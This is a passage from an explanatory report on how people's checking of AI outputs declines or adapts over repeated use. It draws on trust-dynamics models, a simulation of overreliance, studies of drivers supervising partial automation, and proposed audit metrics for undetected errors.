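A falling checking rate is consistent with three of the four rows, which is why researchers have been able to conclude so little from logs of clicks and approvals. They can use the catch rate to distinguish growing complacency from learning where to look, but only if the planted errors resemble the tool's real ones. For example, someone who has learned that a chatbot often gets dates wrong but rarely names will check the dates. If researchers plant a wrong name, this person will miss it and look complacent.

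More than one expectation can be right at once. For example, a programmer might let an automated check handle permissions, read database changes closely, and no longer read test code. Automated checks have already taken over routine permission prompts at Anthropic and, for new users, at Cursor. For chatbot answers and drafted documents, the evidence doesn't clearly favor any of the other three expectations.

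### Models of trust over repeated use

Researchers have tried to predict mathematically how trust in a machine changes with experience. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe a person's trust with two running totals, $\alpha$ for good experiences and $\beta$ for bad ones. Each success adds $w^s$ to $\alpha$, and each failure adds $w^f$ to $\beta$. Predicted trust is

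$$\text{trust} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}.$$

For most people $w^f$ is larger than $w^s$, so a failure counts for more than a success. If the machine succeeds with a constant probability $r$, trust settles at

$$\frac{r\,w^s}{r\,w^s + (1-r)\,w^f}.$$

With $w^s = 20$ and $w^f = 50$, values Guo and Yang use as an illustration, trust in a machine that is right 90% of the time ends up at about 0.78.

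In this model, people change their minds more slowly as they gain experience. Ignoring initial trust, someone who has seen nine successes and one failure has a trust level of 0.78, and one more failure lowers it to 0.64. After 90 successes and 10 failures, the trust level is also 0.78, but one more failure lowers it only to 0.77. If an AI tool suddenly got worse, its longest-standing users would therefore be the slowest to notice.

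The model fitted well in a test on 39 people who supervised simulated drones, with a typical error of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test lasted about an hour, and participants reported their trust after each of 100 trials. Guo and Yang also found people who didn't follow the typical pattern, including "disbelievers" and "oscillators". *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) reports large individual differences in trust in automated driving and casts doubt on whether one general model can capture them. Participants typically lost trust sharply after the automation's first errors and then regained only part of it.

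The drone model is hard to apply to chatbots because users don't see every failure. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, and people notice 30% of its errors and count the rest as successes. They then see a failure rate of 3%, and in Guo and Yang's formula their trust settles at 0.93 instead of 0.78. If this makes them check less, so that they notice only 12% of errors, their trust settles at 0.97. Complacency could therefore grow even in people who learn sensibly from everything they see.

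That argument assumes that people who trust an AI more check it less. Yazan and colleagues found this relationship, but Pyae did not, and suggests that checking may simply be a routine for some people. Accurate predictions of trust might therefore not be enough to predict how much people check.

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) models checking directly and adds the influence of colleagues. In it, 400 simulated people repeatedly choose whether to do a task alone, accept an AI's answer or check it. They learn for certain whether an answer was right only if they check it, and unchecked answers tend to look better than they are. When the AI was poor and the tasks were hard, people who weren't influenced by each other's habits checked 29% of the time. That share fell to almost zero as people became more strongly influenced by seeing others accept unchecked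 answers.

The decline was gradual, with no tipping point, which Biswas notes would make it harder to notice in practice. The simulation also compared remedies, starting from a setting where people checked only 4% of the time. Making checks much easier raised this to 12%, while letting people see their colleagues check raised it to 100%.

That contrast tells us less than it seems to, because Biswas made the influence of seeing others check more than three times as strong as the influence of seeing them accept. In a separate analysis in the same paper, the effort of checking was the most important factor when the AI was poor and the tasks were hard. Biswas offers the model as a way to study mechanisms rather than as a numerical forecast, and it assumes that the AI never improves. The model does suggest measuring whether people check less in teams where they see others not checking, which most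 logs leave out.

### What happened when people supervised cars

People have supervised partly automated cars for longer than they have supervised AI agents. These cars steer themselves and keep their distance from the car ahead, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. As with a coding agent, the system works most of the time and the person has to notice when it doesn't. But a driver may have only a second to react, while someone checking an AI's draft can go back to it the next day.

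For *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent Volvos to 29 people around Boston for four weeks each. Volvo's software changed twice during the project, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. They used video to measure how much of the time drivers were busy with a phone, food, the car's controls or something similar while the automation was on.

| Group | Weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–4 | Hours of automated driving analyzed |
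|---|---|---|---|
| A, original software | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.6, then 1.0 |
| B, after the first update | 7.4% | 24.7% | 2.4, then 0.6 |
| C, after the second update | 31.8% | 33.7% | 18.0, then 7.9 |

Group C's drivers were distracted almost a third of the time from the beginning, and this changed little. A forecaster who had seen groups A and B would have expected that share to start at about 7% and triple. The new software may have made group C's drivers more relaxed. Their training had also emphasized the benefits of the automation, whereas the other groups heard more about its limits.

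Group C may also have gone through the same change faster. Its drivers averaged two hours of analyzed automated driving in the first two weeks, compared with about 10 minutes in group A, so grouping the data by week may have hidden a similar change over hours of use. The other groups' results also call for caution because they come from so little driving. Group B's 24.7% is based on little more than half an hour of automated driving, and group A's rise was not statistically significant. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which ran the study with MIT, had already revised its early results for group A. Its *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) first reported that disengagement more than doubled over the month, and then, after researchers corrected errors in the video coding, that it more than tripled.

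#### Getting used to the automation, or to the car

A rise in distraction over several weeks might have nothing to do with automation. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, tested this by following 30 commuters for six to eight weeks and telling them not to use the automation on one day each week. Drivers used their phones more as the weeks went by, including on the days without automation. They may have become comfortable in an unfamiliar car. Texting was rare in the first week and much more common afterwards, perhaps because people stopped thinking about the cameras.

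Klauer, Han and colleagues, in *Exploring Driver Adaptation to Lower Levels of Automation (L2)*, seem to contradict this. They followed 82 new users of the automation and found that, as drivers spent more hours with it, risky activities such as texting became more common while it was on and less common while it was available but off.

Cooper and colleagues chose which days drivers went without automation, while Klauer and colleagues used moments when drivers had decided to leave it off as their comparison. Drivers in the Cooper study used automation less in heavy traffic and other demanding conditions, when they would probably also leave their phones alone. The new users in the Klauer study may therefore have learned to save their texting for automated stretches, without texting more in total. Anthropic's comparison of manual and auto-mode sessions has the same problem.

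*A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) reports that drivers in the commuter study also took an attention test on the road before and after the six to eight weeks. With the automation on, they paid less attention to driving in the second test, at least on the easier of two sections of highway. This partly fits the idea that people learn where to look, but a driver who relaxes on an easy road is also less ready for a rare surprise there.

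These studies fit growing complacency better than fixed habits, although the study with the best control group provides the weakest evidence that automation is the cause. None followed new users for more than about two months, so they can't show whether people become more careful again after a close call, or where their checking levels off.

#### Learning to satisfy the alarm

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied 14 first-time users of Tesla's Autopilot in *Finding windows of opportunity*. The car flashed a reminder when it detected no hands on the wheel, then escalated to louder alarms if the driver didn't respond. Between the first and fourth weeks, initial reminders per mile driven on Autopilot rose by 26%, while escalated alarms fell by 64%.

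Drivers using partial automation learned how long they could look away before the car warned them, and they spent more time with their hands off the wheel around the reminders. A manager who tracked only the escalated alarms would have wrongly concluded that they had become more attentive. IIHS president David Harkey said in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) that people trained to think "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" will do exactly that. An employer who counted clicks on an AI tool's sources would probably get more clicks, whether or not anyone read the pages.

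Even accident figures can mislead. IIHS found that Nissan Rogues with partial automation had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than vehicles with no crash-avoidance systems. But the apparent benefit was the same on slow roads, where drivers seldom use the automation, so the cause was probably something else about the cars or their drivers. Similarly, an organization that sees fewer AI errors in departments with strict review should check whether those departments have easier work.

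### What to measure, and when to drop a forecast

An organization could learn most of what it needs from regular audits like the one described for AI-written medical notes. Suppose reviewers audit 1,000 outputs and find 40 errors in the AI's originals. Twelve of the errors were in outputs that people had checked, and they caught five. Then $e = 4\%$, $c = 12/40 = 0.3$, $d = 5/12 \approx 0.4$, and there were 3.5 undetected errors per 100 outputs.

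The margin of error on the 3.5 is about 1.1 either way. The catch rate, five out of 40, is much less certain, with a margin of about 10 percentage points. An audit of this size can therefore show whether many more errors are getting through, but not whether people have become slightly less watchful. To detect a change that small, organizations would have to plant errors or audit far more outputs.

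Four indicators would cover most of what a forecast needs:

- undetected errors per 100 outputs, with costly ones counted separately
- the AI's error rate before anyone reviews its work
- the catch rate on errors of constant difficulty, for new and experienced users in the same month
- the number of AI outputs per reviewer

The number of undetected errors shows how much harm may be getting through, while users' catch rates and the number of outputs per reviewer help explain why it changes. If undetected errors rise while the AI's error rate is steady, people are catching fewer errors. If experienced users' catch rate has also dropped below new users', familiarity is a likely cause. If both groups catch fewer errors and the number of outputs per reviewer has doubled, workload is more likely. Approval rates and source clicks are easier to collect, but an organization should rely on them only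 after an audit has shown that they move with the number of undetected errors.

An organization should specify beforehand what result would prove its forecast wrong. If it predicts 30 to 40 undetected errors per 1,000 outputs and the next audit of 1,000 finds 60, the difference is too large to put down to chance. The organization should then replace the forecast rather than wait for the trend to return.

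It should also discard a forecast when a product update changes what people see or have to approve. Anyone who predicted Claude Code approval rates in July 2026 had to start again in August, when auto mode became the default. A new model can also invalidate a forecast if it makes different kinds of mistakes, even if it makes fewer of them. A large group of new users, a move into riskier work, or a bonus for staff who click on more sources can do the same.
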